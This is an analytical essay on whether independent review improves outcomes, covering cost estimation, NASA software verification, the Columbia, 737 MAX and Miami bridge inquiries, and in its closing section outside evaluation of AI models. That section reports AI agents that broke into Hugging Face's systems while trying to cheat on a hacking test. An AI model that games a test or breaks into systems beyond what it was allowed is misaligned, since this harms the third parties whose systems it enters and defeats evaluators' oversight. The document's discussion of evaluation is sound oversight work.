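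Sweden is a rough comparison for Norway because its transport agency checks cost estimates mostly in-house, without the finance ministry acting as gatekeeper. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects* compares the two countries using official documents and ten interviews. Both require formal estimates of uncertainty, and both still build projects whose costs exceed their benefits when politicians want them. According to the study, Norway avoids some overruns largely by predicting cost increases and raising budgets to match.

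Swedish overruns have continued, but the comparison with Norway can't show how an outside review would have affected them, because Sweden's records of final costs are too patchy and the two countries differ in much besides the review. The study adds that Swedish planners also use probability ranges, and that research in Sweden found these ranges much too narrow compared with the actual spread of costs. A better estimating method may not be enough if the people using it still leave out what could go wrong.

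### Independent estimates of weapons costs

The US Department of Defense has used independent cost estimates for much longer than Norway has. The office that manages a weapons programme makes its own estimate, and analysts outside that office's chain of command make another. Each military service has a cost agency for this purpose. A separate group under the Secretary of Defense has estimated the costs of major programmes since the early 1970s. Since the 1980s, federal law has required an independent estimate before these programmes can move into full development or production.

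Congress strengthened this arrangement with the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009. The act created the office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), whose director needs the Senate's approval. CAPE has to make or approve an independent estimate before a major programme passes its main decision points. The act also required officials to disclose how confident they were that the estimate they adopted would be enough, and to explain their choice if that confidence was below 80 per cent. CAPE's analysts don't answer to the programme they assess, but they work for the same department as its staff.

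An independent estimate changes a budget only if officials adopt it, and they have more reason to prefer a lower figure when money is short. Suppose the Air Force has $10 billion and plans to buy 100 aircraft at an estimated $100 million each, but independent analysts put the price at $125 million each. When money is plentiful, the Air Force can ask for another $2.5 billion. When money is short, it must give up 20 aircraft or take the money from another programme, so it will probably fight harder for its own estimate. If that estimate is used and the analysts were right, the programme will overrun by 25 per cent.

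In *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process on Cost Growth of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2014), McNicol and Wu of the Institute for Defense Analyses compared how much the cost of each weapon had grown in programmes that began full development at different times, after adjusting for changes in the number ordered. They then examined whether the differences followed changes in the Pentagon's rules for buying weapons or changes in how much money was available.

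The availability of money mattered more. Costs grew considerably more in programmes started when budgets were tight than in those started when budgets were generous. Once McNicol and Wu accounted for this, most changes in the Pentagon's rules made little detectable difference. They think tight budgets encourage the services to adopt unrealistically low estimates to fit in more programmes, despite the Pentagon's reviews.

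Their result is a reason to be cautious about before-and-after studies such as the Norwegian ones. If a government introduces a reform just as money becomes easier to get, overruns may fall because of the money rather than the reform. But the result doesn't directly test independent estimates, because the rules they studied covered many other things. American defence budgets have also switched between lean and generous only a few times since the 1960s, so something else about those periods could explain the pattern. For example, tight budgets might lead Congress to spread purchases over more years, which would raise the cost of each weapon even if the original estimate had been honest.

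The study was also too early to judge the 2009 reform, because programmes that started under the new law had had only a few years to overrun. A better test would compare programmes that started in the same funding climate, some with budgets set at the independent estimate and others at the service's own lower estimate. It would also have to compare the weapons' final costs, as well as the overruns.

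## Whether separate software testers find faults earlier and cheaper

Outside cost estimators may correct a budget without changing what the project costs, but separate software testers are supposed to lower the cost itself by finding faults early, when they can be cheaper to repair. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) would pay for itself if it saved enough on repairs. NASA has funded much of the research on whether it does, but the direct comparisons cover only a few projects and their results conflict.

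### The cost of a late fault

If a requirement for satellite software gives an angle in the wrong units, correcting it before design begins means changing one line in a document. Once the software is built, programmers also have to rewrite code, repeat tests and revise the manual. *Methodology Evaluation*, Page's paper for a 1981 NASA workshop, describes a common belief that the cost of correcting an error roughly doubles with each phase of a project. By that rule, a requirements error could cost 16 times as much to correct during acceptance testing (the final tests on behalf of the users) and 32 times as much once the software is in operation.

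Jerry Page worked for Computer Sciences Corporation, which wrote satellite-support software for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Goddard's Software Engineering Laboratory kept detailed records of this work. In the four projects Page analysed, an error found during coding took about half as much effort to correct as the average error. This rose to 1.1 times the average in system testing, 2.3 times in acceptance testing and 4.3 times in operation, which fits well with the rule that the effort doubles at each stage.

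These records don't show how much earlier discovery would save, because the faults found late may be harder to fix at any stage. Suppose tangled faults always cost five times as much to fix as simple ones. If programmers find the simple ones during coding and the tangled ones emerge in operation, the records will show late faults costing five times as much, even though finding them sooner would have saved nothing. Late discovery surely adds some cost, since late corrections mean repeating finished work, but it is hard to say how much.

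Even if all of the increase is real, a separate team may not pay for itself on a small project. Page estimated that system and acceptance testing took about 30 per cent of a project's budget, and assumed that half of this went on correcting errors. Making those corrections during coding would halve their cost and save 7.5 per cent of the budget. But the team would cost about 15 per cent of the budget, and Page expected the developers' work with it to cost another 10 per cent.

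The rest of the saving would have to come after delivery. Page put maintenance on these four projects at only about 15 per cent of their development cost, so a team that eliminated maintenance would still not quite have broken even. The potential saving is larger for systems that stay in use longer, because maintaining them can cost as much as developing them.

### Seven measures of success

NASA tried the method on two satellite-support projects that started in October 1979. Page compared them with two similar projects that had no separate team and had gone into operation about two years earlier. The separate team came from another part of the same company and averaged just over one full-time person. It checked the requirements and design, ran its own system tests, and reported every fault it found without fixing any. Page defined success on seven measures.

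| Measure | Target | Result with the separate team |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, as a share of recorded errors | 50% lower | 84–90% lower |
| Share of design errors affecting several components | 50% lower | 26% and 23%, against 23% and 18% before |
| Relative cost of correcting an error found after acceptance testing began | 20–25% lower | Unchanged |
| Share of development cost spent on system and acceptance testing | Below the usual 29% | 26.6% and 31.1% |
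| Share of errors found after acceptance testing began | 50% lower | 15.6% and 17.5%, against 18.2% and 23.0% before |
| Errors in operation per thousand lines of new code | Below the usual 0.5–0.6 | Above the usual rate on both projects |
| Developers' cost per thousand lines of new code | No more than the usual 1.7 staff-months | 2.2 staff-months |

Page counted the first measure as a success, the next five as no real change and the last as a clear failure. The team's work required another 16 to 18 per cent of the development effort. Including this work, the two projects cost about 85 per cent more than the earlier pair, and the software was no better. Page called the arrangement a "management headache". The laboratory's later paper, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, concludes that in these cases the method helped neither the process nor the product.

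The laboratory didn't formally record errors until coding began, so the low count after that point suggests that the team had already cleared up most misunderstandings about the requirements. But this early work didn't reduce the errors that reached users. That result is unlikely to improve with time, because the new projects had been in maintenance for only five or six months, compared with 14 and 25 months for the earlier ones, and more errors could still appear.

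The 85 per cent figure probably overstates the effort added by having a separate team. The developers' 2.2 staff-months and the team's own work come to about 2.6 staff-months per thousand lines. If that was 85 per cent more than the earlier pair, those two projects must have taken about 1.4, well below the usual 1.7. Compared with a typical project, the increase was closer to 50 per cent. Page also blamed "some other problems" for part of the developers' low productivity, and with only two projects on each side there is no way to tell how large that part was.

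Working conditions were also poor. Developers shared their computers with the people who flew the satellites, and lost an estimated 20 to 40 per cent of their booked sessions to breakdowns and launch delays. The separate team needed time on the same machines. Developers were already at odds with the analysts who wrote the requirements, the acceptance testers and the customer, and the separate team added another possible source of conflict. Page admitted making many mistakes in this first attempt and thought a third would go better.

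Page's projects already had a separate group for acceptance tests, so the trial measured the effect of adding a second one. A project whose developers do all their own testing might gain more from separate testers.

### Testers who replaced some of the developers' work

Until 1992, the laboratory's developers tested the finished system and then handed it to acceptance testers, who ran very similar tests again. The laboratory then merged the two rounds and gave them to an independent test team whose members knew how satellites operate. The team tested each portion of the software while the developers wrote the next one.

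Waligora and Coon, in *Improving the Software Testing Process in NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory*, compared nine projects completed this way with six from the years just before. Testing fell from 41 to 31 per cent of total effort, as the developers' part fell from 22 to 4 per cent and the independent testers' part rose from 19 to 27. The cost of each new line of code fell by 23 per cent overall, by 35 per cent on the large ground systems and by 10 per cent on the simulators used to test them. The simulators were finished 29 per cent faster, but the ground systems took nearly as long as before.

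The effect on quality is less clear. Recorded errors fell from 2.8 to 1.5 per thousand lines, which could mean the developers made fewer mistakes or the testers missed more. Waligora and Coon say that only errors found in operation could settle this, but most of the new systems had barely entered service. Their conclusion that costs fell "without sacrificing quality" was therefore premature.

The results also don't show that independence saved the money, because separate testers had examined the earlier projects too. The laboratory had removed a duplicate round of tests and started the remaining one sooner, and either change could have cut costs. Part of the fall in cost may also have been a return to normal, since the cost of a new line of code had risen somewhat in the preceding period. Still, the laboratory's experience weakens the objection that outsiders must slow a project down. Costs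 rose sharply in Page's trial, where a separate team was an extra layer, but fell here, where outsiders took over work that developers had been doing.

### Two groups with the same requirements

NASA's Langley Research Center funded a more controlled comparison at Virginia Tech. Two groups designed, wrote and tested software from the same requirements, but only one had a separate checking team, which followed a version of a US Army evaluation method (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999, *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation*). The work dates to autumn 1995 (Arthur and Groener, 1997, *An Assessment of SEES Based on Operational Experiences*).

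In the first report, *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), the group with the separate team found errors earlier and needed much less time to remove each one. In *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), that group's finished software was also substantially more robust in tests of whether it operated correctly. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, report that the group found errors a full phase of development earlier and removed them with half the effort. They also report better documentation, which they attribute to checkers who kept insisting that the developers deal with the problems they had found.

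Giving both groups the same requirements removes one of the main weaknesses of Page's comparison, in which the projects with a separate team may have been harder. But each side had only one group, and groups differ. Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked from a single specification, and some of their programs were far more reliable than others. Even if a checking team had no effect, the group that had one would produce the better program about half the time.

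The Virginia Tech researchers tested their results for significance, but a test on many faults from two groups can only show that the groups differed. It can't separate the effect of the checkers from that of a more capable programmer. *A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997) describes the work as a quasi-experiment and as preparation for a more expensive true experiment. The publications on this work also seem to describe the same comparison, so their agreement shouldn't count as replication.

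The average time to remove a fault is also a poor measure of cost. Suppose one group finds 20 faults that take five hours each to remove. A second group finds the same 20, and its checkers also report 20 trivial ones that take an hour each. The second group's average is three hours per fault, but it spends 120 hours on corrections, compared with 100 for the first group. Neither total includes the checkers' own time, which Page's cost figures included.

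### Why the studies disagree

The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Page and the Virginia Tech researchers both found that a separate team helped clear up problems in the early stages. They reached different conclusions about whether this led to a better product, and only Page reported the full cost of the people involved. An outsider who reads the requirements before anyone writes code may therefore be worth having even where a full separate team is not.

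Project size should matter because a checking team has to learn the system before it can find much. If learning it takes half a staff-year, that adds 6 per cent to a project of eight staff-years but less than 1 per cent to one of 80. Most projects in Page's environment took four to 12 staff-years. Page expected separate checking to become cost-effective at about ten to 12 staff-years, or at five to six for software that flies on a spacecraft, where a failure costs more. Arthur and Nance cite the software engineer Robert Lewis's estimate that full checking adds 10 to 18 per cent to development costs, with the lower figure for larger projects. But size can't explain the better result at Virginia Tech, since software written for a university study was presumably smaller than NASA's.

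The developers' experience is a more promising explanation. Page's technical staff had worked professionally for an average of 8.5 years, about four of them on this kind of software. The Virginia Tech developers were probably students. Beginners are likely to misread more requirements and leave more obvious mistakes for somebody else to find. Experienced developers will already have removed many of the easy faults, leaving harder ones that both developers and testers tend to miss.

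Handing work from one group to another also takes time. Page points out that documents never describe a system completely and that few people can absorb them quickly, so every newcomer has questions that only the developers can answer. On a team of five or six people, answering them can take a noticeable share of the week. Page had expected this to add 10 per cent to the developers' costs, but those costs were about 30 per cent above average, although the separate team wasn't the only cause.

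With so few projects, chance alone could explain the disagreement. Satellite-support software at Goddard varied widely in cost before anybody tried a separate team, and the two earlier projects in Page's comparison happened to be cheap. Nobody appears to have run a study that could reliably detect a 10 per cent saving, which would need dozens of similar projects randomly assigned to have a separate team or not.

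### How to calculate a high return

To judge whether independent verification and validation (IV&V) saves money, researchers have usually counted the faults an IV&V team found and estimated what those faults would have cost later. Hunt (2012), in *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation*, cites a 2008 NASA study that reported returns from 1.5 to 12 and found no common method for calculating them. Even case studies that used the same method produced different results.

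The most important assumption is about what would have happened to the faults without the team. Hunt says most studies assume that every fault would have reached users, and then apply a rule of thumb that a fault costing $1 to fix in the design costs $10 in testing and $100 in live use.

Suppose a team costs $1,000 and finds 50 faults in the design, each of which costs $1 to fix. A fault that would otherwise have reached users saves $99, and one that the developers would have caught in testing saves $9. If s is the share that would have reached users, the total saving is

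50 × (99s + 9(1 − s)) = 450 + 4,500s

| Share that would have reached users | Money saved | Saved for each dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| All | $4,950 | $4.95 |
| One in five | $1,350 | $1.35 |
| None | $450 | $0.45 |

The testing team breaks even if about 12 per cent of the faults it finds would otherwise have reached users. An analyst can therefore report a fivefold return or a heavy loss from the same team and the same 50 faults, depending on the share they assume. Nobody can observe this share directly, because once the team reports a fault, the developers can no longer find it themselves.

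The assumed repair costs matter almost as much. In Page's records, an error in operation took three to five times as much effort to correct as one in system testing, while the rule of thumb is ten times. If a fault in live use cost $40 to fix instead of $100, the return in the first row would fall from $4.95 to $1.95. These figures cover only the repair. If a fault destroys a satellite, the repair is a trivial part of the loss, and preventing one such fault could justify many years of checking.

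The starting date also matters. Arthur and Nance cite 1981 estimates by the analyst Jane Radatz, in which teams that started when coding began recovered 20 to 28 per cent of their cost, while those that started with the requirements recovered 92 to 180 per cent. This fits the economic argument, but these are again estimates of avoided costs.

*A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) examined 695 errors that a separate team had found in software for updating the Space Shuttle's flight settings on launch day. In components whose developers had supplied all the usual documents, the team found 88 per cent of these errors before coding began, compared with 25 per cent in the other components. The study concluded that the team had reduced the project's overall cost, but it had no data on actual costs and relied on savings figures from earlier studies.

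Their data do support a narrower point, that outsiders can find faults early only if builders give them something to examine. But the study left out errors the developers found themselves. The outside team reported very few errors in the last round of testing, and Neal and colleagues took this as a sign that few remained, but the developers might have caught the rest, or everybody might have missed them. The study also lacked information on how serious the errors were.

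Many of the people who calculated these returns worked in the business they were assessing. An employee of Intermetrics, the contractor that had done the checking, co-wrote the Shuttle study, and NASA's own IV&V facility published it. The same employee later co-wrote a study of returns on similar NASA software. Another estimate came partly from a contractor at the facility. Hunt, a consultant, complains about the lack of an agreed measure but still concludes that IV&V is worth the cost. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they matter because one unobservable assumption can change the answer tenfold, and the people choosing it had reason to prefer a high return.

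### Which projects get a separate team

NASA uses separate teams mainly because of the harm a software failure could do. The best-documented example is the Space Shuttle's flight software. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, studied the team that NASA brought in to check this software in 1988. By 1999 the team had raised 164 issues that a crew might notice or that could threaten a mission. About half turned out to need no change. The other 80 led to corrections or proposed changes, 13 of them for faults that could have endangered a mission. In the last few years of the study, the team cost about 3 per cent of the annual software budget.

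Across ten releases, the team raised 24 issues before the developers released the software to NASA and 27 afterwards, usually with about a year left before a flight, so most of its findings were not especially early. The developers of the main flight software found 886 defects before release and 209 after it. In proportion, the team added little to the early total and rather more to the late one. This fits the argument for fresh eyes better than the argument for cheap early repairs, because the team seems to have contributed mainly by noticing problems that a very careful developer had missed.

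Software released before the team arrived had flown with nine faults of the most serious kind, compared with one in software released afterwards. That is encouraging, but Zelkowitz and Rus acknowledge that other improvements during the same years may have affected how developers found errors. There had also been less time to discover faults in the newer releases.

NASA can't afford a separate software-checking team for every project it thinks should have one. Each year it selects the projects with the greatest likelihood and worst consequences of failure, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, a statement by the agency's Inspector General on a 2014 audit. In the 2014 fiscal year it selected 17 projects but had money for only 13. The other four, three Earth-observing missions and a communications satellite, had to accept the risk or find another way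 to reduce it. Over 20 years, NASA had spent more than $82 million running the building that housed its checkers, although it didn't own the building and had no legal duty to maintain it. The Inspector General estimated that cheaper premises could free up to $9.7 million over four years for checking software.

Because NASA can't fund separate testing for every project it selects, researchers could make a fairer comparison than any in the existing studies. Over many years, they could compare the costs, delays and faults in operation of selected projects that got the money with those of selected projects that didn't. Both groups met the same standard of risk, unlike the projects NASA never selected. However, NASA probably funds the most worrying projects first, and four satellites a year is a small sample.

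## Whether independent review prevents accidents

Fatal accidents are too rare for researchers to compare reviewed and unreviewed projects as they did with Norwegian roads, so most of the evidence comes from official inquiries into single disasters. Investigators can read e-mails and interview engineers to work out why reviewers missed a fault, which a study of averages wouldn't show. But they can't estimate from one disaster how often similar reviews succeed.

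### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

In January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of foam insulation from its fuel tank hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen the strike on film and tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers had already decided that foam was only a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers expected the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe while denying them the pictures they needed. If managers had recognised the damage within the first week, NASA might have been able to rescue the crew with another shuttle, though almost everything would have had to go right.

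Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were "largely silent". The board attributed this partly to how safety work was funded. The shuttle programme bought services from NASA's safety offices, so its managers helped decide how closely their own work was reviewed. Congress's auditors had criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it. One safety official at the Johnson Space Center worked for the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at the same time, and had to give an independent assessment of his or her own activities before each launch.

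After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from its programmes. NASA created the office but gave it no direct authority, and safety work around the agency still depended on programmes for funding.

Money was only part of the reason for the silence. Safety staff also couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own, so the programme's engineers usually knew more in any argument. The board also complained that specialists in system safety worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on designs. This supports part of the case against separation, because NASA's safety staff were too far from the programme's engineers, although they were also too close to its managers.

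The board recommended a technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Graham Warwick, in FlightGlobal, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Waivers mattered because NASA had identified 4,222 hazards that could destroy a shuttle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. It had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

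One of the board's models was the US Navy's reactor programme, which had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. The Navy's technical authority makes the engineering decisions that affect safety rather than leaving safety to separate inspectors. The board therefore wanted people who were independent of the schedule and budget but deeply involved in the engineering. It also warned that extra layers of protection complicate an organisation and can themselves cause failures.

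### What NASA built, and the flights that followed

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to produce a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle flew again. NASA chose Walter Cantrell, a retired admiral who had briefed the board on submarine safety, to help set up the authority. SpaceNews reported that NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, called creating it one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations.

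NASA soon changed the design, keeping the separate funding but spreading the authority among people closer to the projects. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* describes three authorities, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. According to slides published by the National Academies, these powers start with NASA's head and pass down to staff who work within the programmes. The engineering authority passes through the directors of NASA's centres. Programmes don't control the money for any of this work.

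A dispute in 2006 tested the new arrangement. Programme managers wanted to launch the shuttle Discovery, but officials outside the programme appealed because foam might break off another part of the tank. Michael Griffin, who had succeeded O'Keefe, heard the appeal and approved the launch. He argues in NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013) that the process worked well, because such a major decision deserved top management's attention.

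The shuttle returned safely, but that doesn't show that Griffin was right, since a launch with a 2 per cent chance of disaster will usually succeed. The objectors could take their concern to the head of the agency, which the engineers worried about Columbia had failed to do. But they couldn't stop the launch, because Griffin, who was also responsible for NASA's schedule, could overrule them.

NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia and lost none. Before that it had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

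(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68

Even if the reforms had achieved nothing, NASA would have had about a two-in-three chance of the same record. It would have needed about 168 safe flights in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and the shuttle flew only 135 times.

Even a longer record could not have isolated the effect of the technical authority, because NASA made other changes too. By April 2005, according to Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005), it had also moved control of the shuttle to headquarters, given mission managers more training and raised the status of its safety office. It redesigned the part of the tank that had shed the foam, and crews began inspecting their shuttles in orbit. Despite these changes, a large piece of foam broke off during the next flight, in July 2005. It missed the shuttle, and NASA waited almost a year before flying again.

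### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every new airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Since 2009 Boeing has run a unit of its own employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50 staff. Delegation gives the job to people who know the aircraft well, as critics of separation recommend, but the unit's members were neither managerially nor financially independent of Boeing.

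Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor led a software system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House of Representatives' transport committee investigated Boeing and the FAA. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), cites a 2016 Boeing survey of employees delegated to act as the FAA's representatives. Of those who responded, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey suggests that many of these employees found it hard to represent the FAA, though it doesn't show that pressure changed any particular approval.

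The committee also found that Boeing had withheld information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the delegated employees knew about the test, but nobody told the FAA. The transport department's Inspector General reported in 2021 that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modest change to an existing system, and that the FAA's engineers didn't fully understand it.

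Giving the whole job to the FAA wouldn't necessarily have solved this problem. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training 737 MAX pilots needed. The two had learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than they had told the group, and they didn't correct the mistake. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The group's members were government employees, but they relied on Boeing for the facts.

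The FAA also failed to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash, though it had the independence and legal authority to do so. It had a strong reason to act, because it had estimated that without a correction the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Instead, it told airlines to remind pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

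Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing selects for the unit, and Boeing's managers face penalties for interfering with their work. An expert panel appointed by the FAA reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But the company could still punish members through their pay or through layoffs.

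The FAA still delegates work to Boeing, and renewed the company's authorisation for three years from June 2025. It had taken back the task of issuing the final safety certificate for each new aircraft, in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began taking weekly turns to issue these certificates.

Boeing and the FAA certify aircraft in alternating weeks, which could produce better evidence than any inquiry. If the week in which an aircraft is finished is roughly random, researchers could compare the defects that airlines later find in aircraft certified by each. The comparison would work only if Boeing didn't steer its more troublesome aircraft towards its own weeks. Researchers would also learn little about a case like MCAS, because these certificates confirm that Boeing has built an aircraft to the approved design, not that the design is safe.

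### A bridge check that left out the connections

On 15 March 2018 an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a road in Miami. AASHTO Journal, a highway trade publication, reported that six people died and ten were injured. A separate engineering firm had certified the design 13 months earlier. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined why that firm hadn't noticed the bridge was too weak.

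Florida requires an independent check of unusual bridges. The checking firm must have no other role in the project and must verify the design with different software and methods from the designer's. FIGG, which designed the bridge, had planned to have another of its own offices do the check, but state officials told it in June 2016 that the checker had to be a separate firm. The engineering firm Louis Berger bid $110,000, and two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten.

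Louis Berger built its own computer model of the finished bridge and checked the forces within its main parts. It didn't analyse the connections between those parts, or the construction stages when only part of the bridge would be standing. The bridge failed at a connection when only its main span was in place.

The engineer who did the check told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections, but that FIGG hadn't agreed to the time and money it would take. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reduced the scope of the contract. The rules required Louis Berger to consider the stages of construction, but the state's manual didn't specifically require a check of every connection. Louis Berger still certified that the plans met all the requirements.

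A check of the connections would probably have exposed the error. FIGG's figure for the force on the connection that failed was 46 per cent too low, and FIGG had overestimated the connection's strength. One of its computer models gave a force about twice as large as the one FIGG used. After the collapse, four federal engineers each modelled the bridge with different software, and their figures for this force differed by only about 2 per cent. Four of the main span's 11 connections were too weak for the required loads, so a random check of three would have had a 79 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

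Louis Berger also wasn't qualified for the job. In 2013 the state had rejected the firm's application to work on complex concrete bridges because its engineers hadn't shown enough relevant experience. A processing error then led the state's website to list the firm as qualified. FIGG relied on the website, and the state didn't check its own records when the certificates arrived. These lapses resemble the shirking that Sagan warned about.

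The case fits the view that how checkers are appointed and paid matters most. FIGG chose the checker and negotiated the fee, much as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors, and had little reason to pay for a more thorough check. But the checker also lacked experience and left out work the rules required, and a single collapse can't show which problem mattered most. The firm might have missed the same error even if the state had chosen it and paid the same fee. The NTSB put more weight on the scope of the check and concluded that the collapse "might have been prevented" if the manual had required a qualified reviewer to verify every connection.

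There was one more chance for an outside review in the days before the collapse, when cracks appeared that were more than 40 times wider than engineers generally accept. FIGG decided to tighten the steel rods inside the cracked part of the bridge. According to the firm that supervised construction, someone at a meeting on the morning of the collapse asked for a review of the plan first. A change to the design would have required one, but in practice FIGG decided whether its own plan counted as a change, and it maintained that it was only returning the bridge to an earlier condition. The span fell immediately after workers tightened the rods. Six lanes of the road below were open, according to NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*.

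### What checks might have caught in 800 structural failures

A study of many failures can show whether the Florida case was unusual. In 1976 Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider of ETH Zurich published *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems bei Bauwerken*, an analysis of 800 cases of damage to buildings and other structures. They asked how people could have caught the errors that led to the damage in time.

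| How someone could have found the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary care by the next person to work on the project | 32% |
| Additional checks | 55% |
| Practically impossible to find in time | 13% |

The study didn't establish that the additional checks had to come from outsiders, although the 55 per cent is often taken as support for independent checking. A colleague of the designer might have found many of the same errors. The 32 per cent supports Deming's argument for building quality into the work, since a builder could have found these errors by more carefully reading drawings and calculations that people had to read anyway.

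Matousek and Schneider were also judging with hindsight. Once a beam has collapsed, it is easy to see which calculation somebody should have repeated. A checker who receives the plans beforehand has to choose what to repeat from hundreds of calculations, most of them correct, and may miss the error even when looking in the right place. If additional checks caught only 60 per cent of the errors they could have caught, they would have found 33 per cent of all errors instead of 55 per cent.

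Hindsight is less of a problem in the Florida case than with Columbia. In Florida, a checker needed to examine only 11 connections, and the engineer says he proposed doing so before the collapse. In Columbia's case, foam had probably come off on every earlier shuttle flight, and managers were tracking thousands of other hazards that could also have destroyed the vehicle, so even a safety office with plenty of money and authority might have spent its time on a different hazard.

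The sample may also make the projects' existing checks look less useful than they were, because it contains only errors that those checks missed. If the checks had caught nine errors in ten, the study would have included only some of the remaining tenth.

### Successes that inquiries leave out

Inquiries begin with a failure, so they rarely examine reviews that prevented one, or projects that succeeded without a review. This can make a useful review look worthless. Suppose a country builds 1,000 equally risky bridges and reviews 900 of them, and that a review halves the risk of collapse. Reviewed bridges would still account for about 82% of expected collapses, because there are nine times as many of them.

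| | Bridges | Collapses | Risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Not reviewed | 100 | 2 | 2% |

Suppose 900 bridges pass an independent review and nine of them later collapse, when about 18 would have collapsed without it. If two unreviewed bridges also collapse, investigators who examine only the 11 collapses will find that nine of the bridges had passed a review, and they might conclude that reviews don't work. To see that reviews prevented collapses, they would also have to count the bridges that are still standing.

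The same omission can also make a harmless arrangement look dangerous. NASA's safety staff depended on the programmes they oversaw throughout the shuttle's first 113 flights, 111 of which returned safely. Because that dependence was present on every flight, it can't by itself explain why the other two ended in disaster. The FAA also relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. Either arrangement may still have been unsound, because a weakness can exist for years before circumstances expose it. The inquiries also leave out the drawbacks of stronger review, such as launches that a more cautious authority would have delayed unnecessarily.

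Comparing failure rates avoids this problem because it counts successes too. The Columbia board cited one such comparison. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit funded by the US government, checks each Air Force rocket from design to launch and confirms in writing that it is ready. The board reported that 2.9 per cent of these launches failed, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector, and credited the corporation's work with a significant reduction in engineering errors.

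If outside checking caused the whole difference, it would prevent about four failures in five. But the Air Force and commercial companies may have used different rockets, and the Air Force may have spent more on manufacturing and testing because its satellites were so valuable. The figures came from a 2002 briefing at the Aerospace Corporation, which had an interest in the result. A fairer comparison would use the same type of rocket, with and without outside checking, over enough launches to rule out luck.

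## The terms on which outsiders evaluate AI companies

The Aerospace Corporation follows an Air Force rocket from design to launch. Outside evaluators of AI models have usually started work much later, when a model is nearly finished and about to be released. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators earlier access and show them far more. The terms they have announced since then vary a good deal, and OpenAI's fall short of what its chief executive promised.

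### Tests of nearly finished models

METR (2026) described the terms on which it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR send questions and tasks to the final version of the model and read its raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR took no payment for testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

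Companies have given some outside reviewers less than a week before release and others more than 20 working days. A longer test lets evaluators design new methods and repeat doubtful results, but it can delay the release.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR accepted that tests just before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model for hacking. But it wanted companies to look for dangerous abilities earlier, because a model can do harm before its release. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills.

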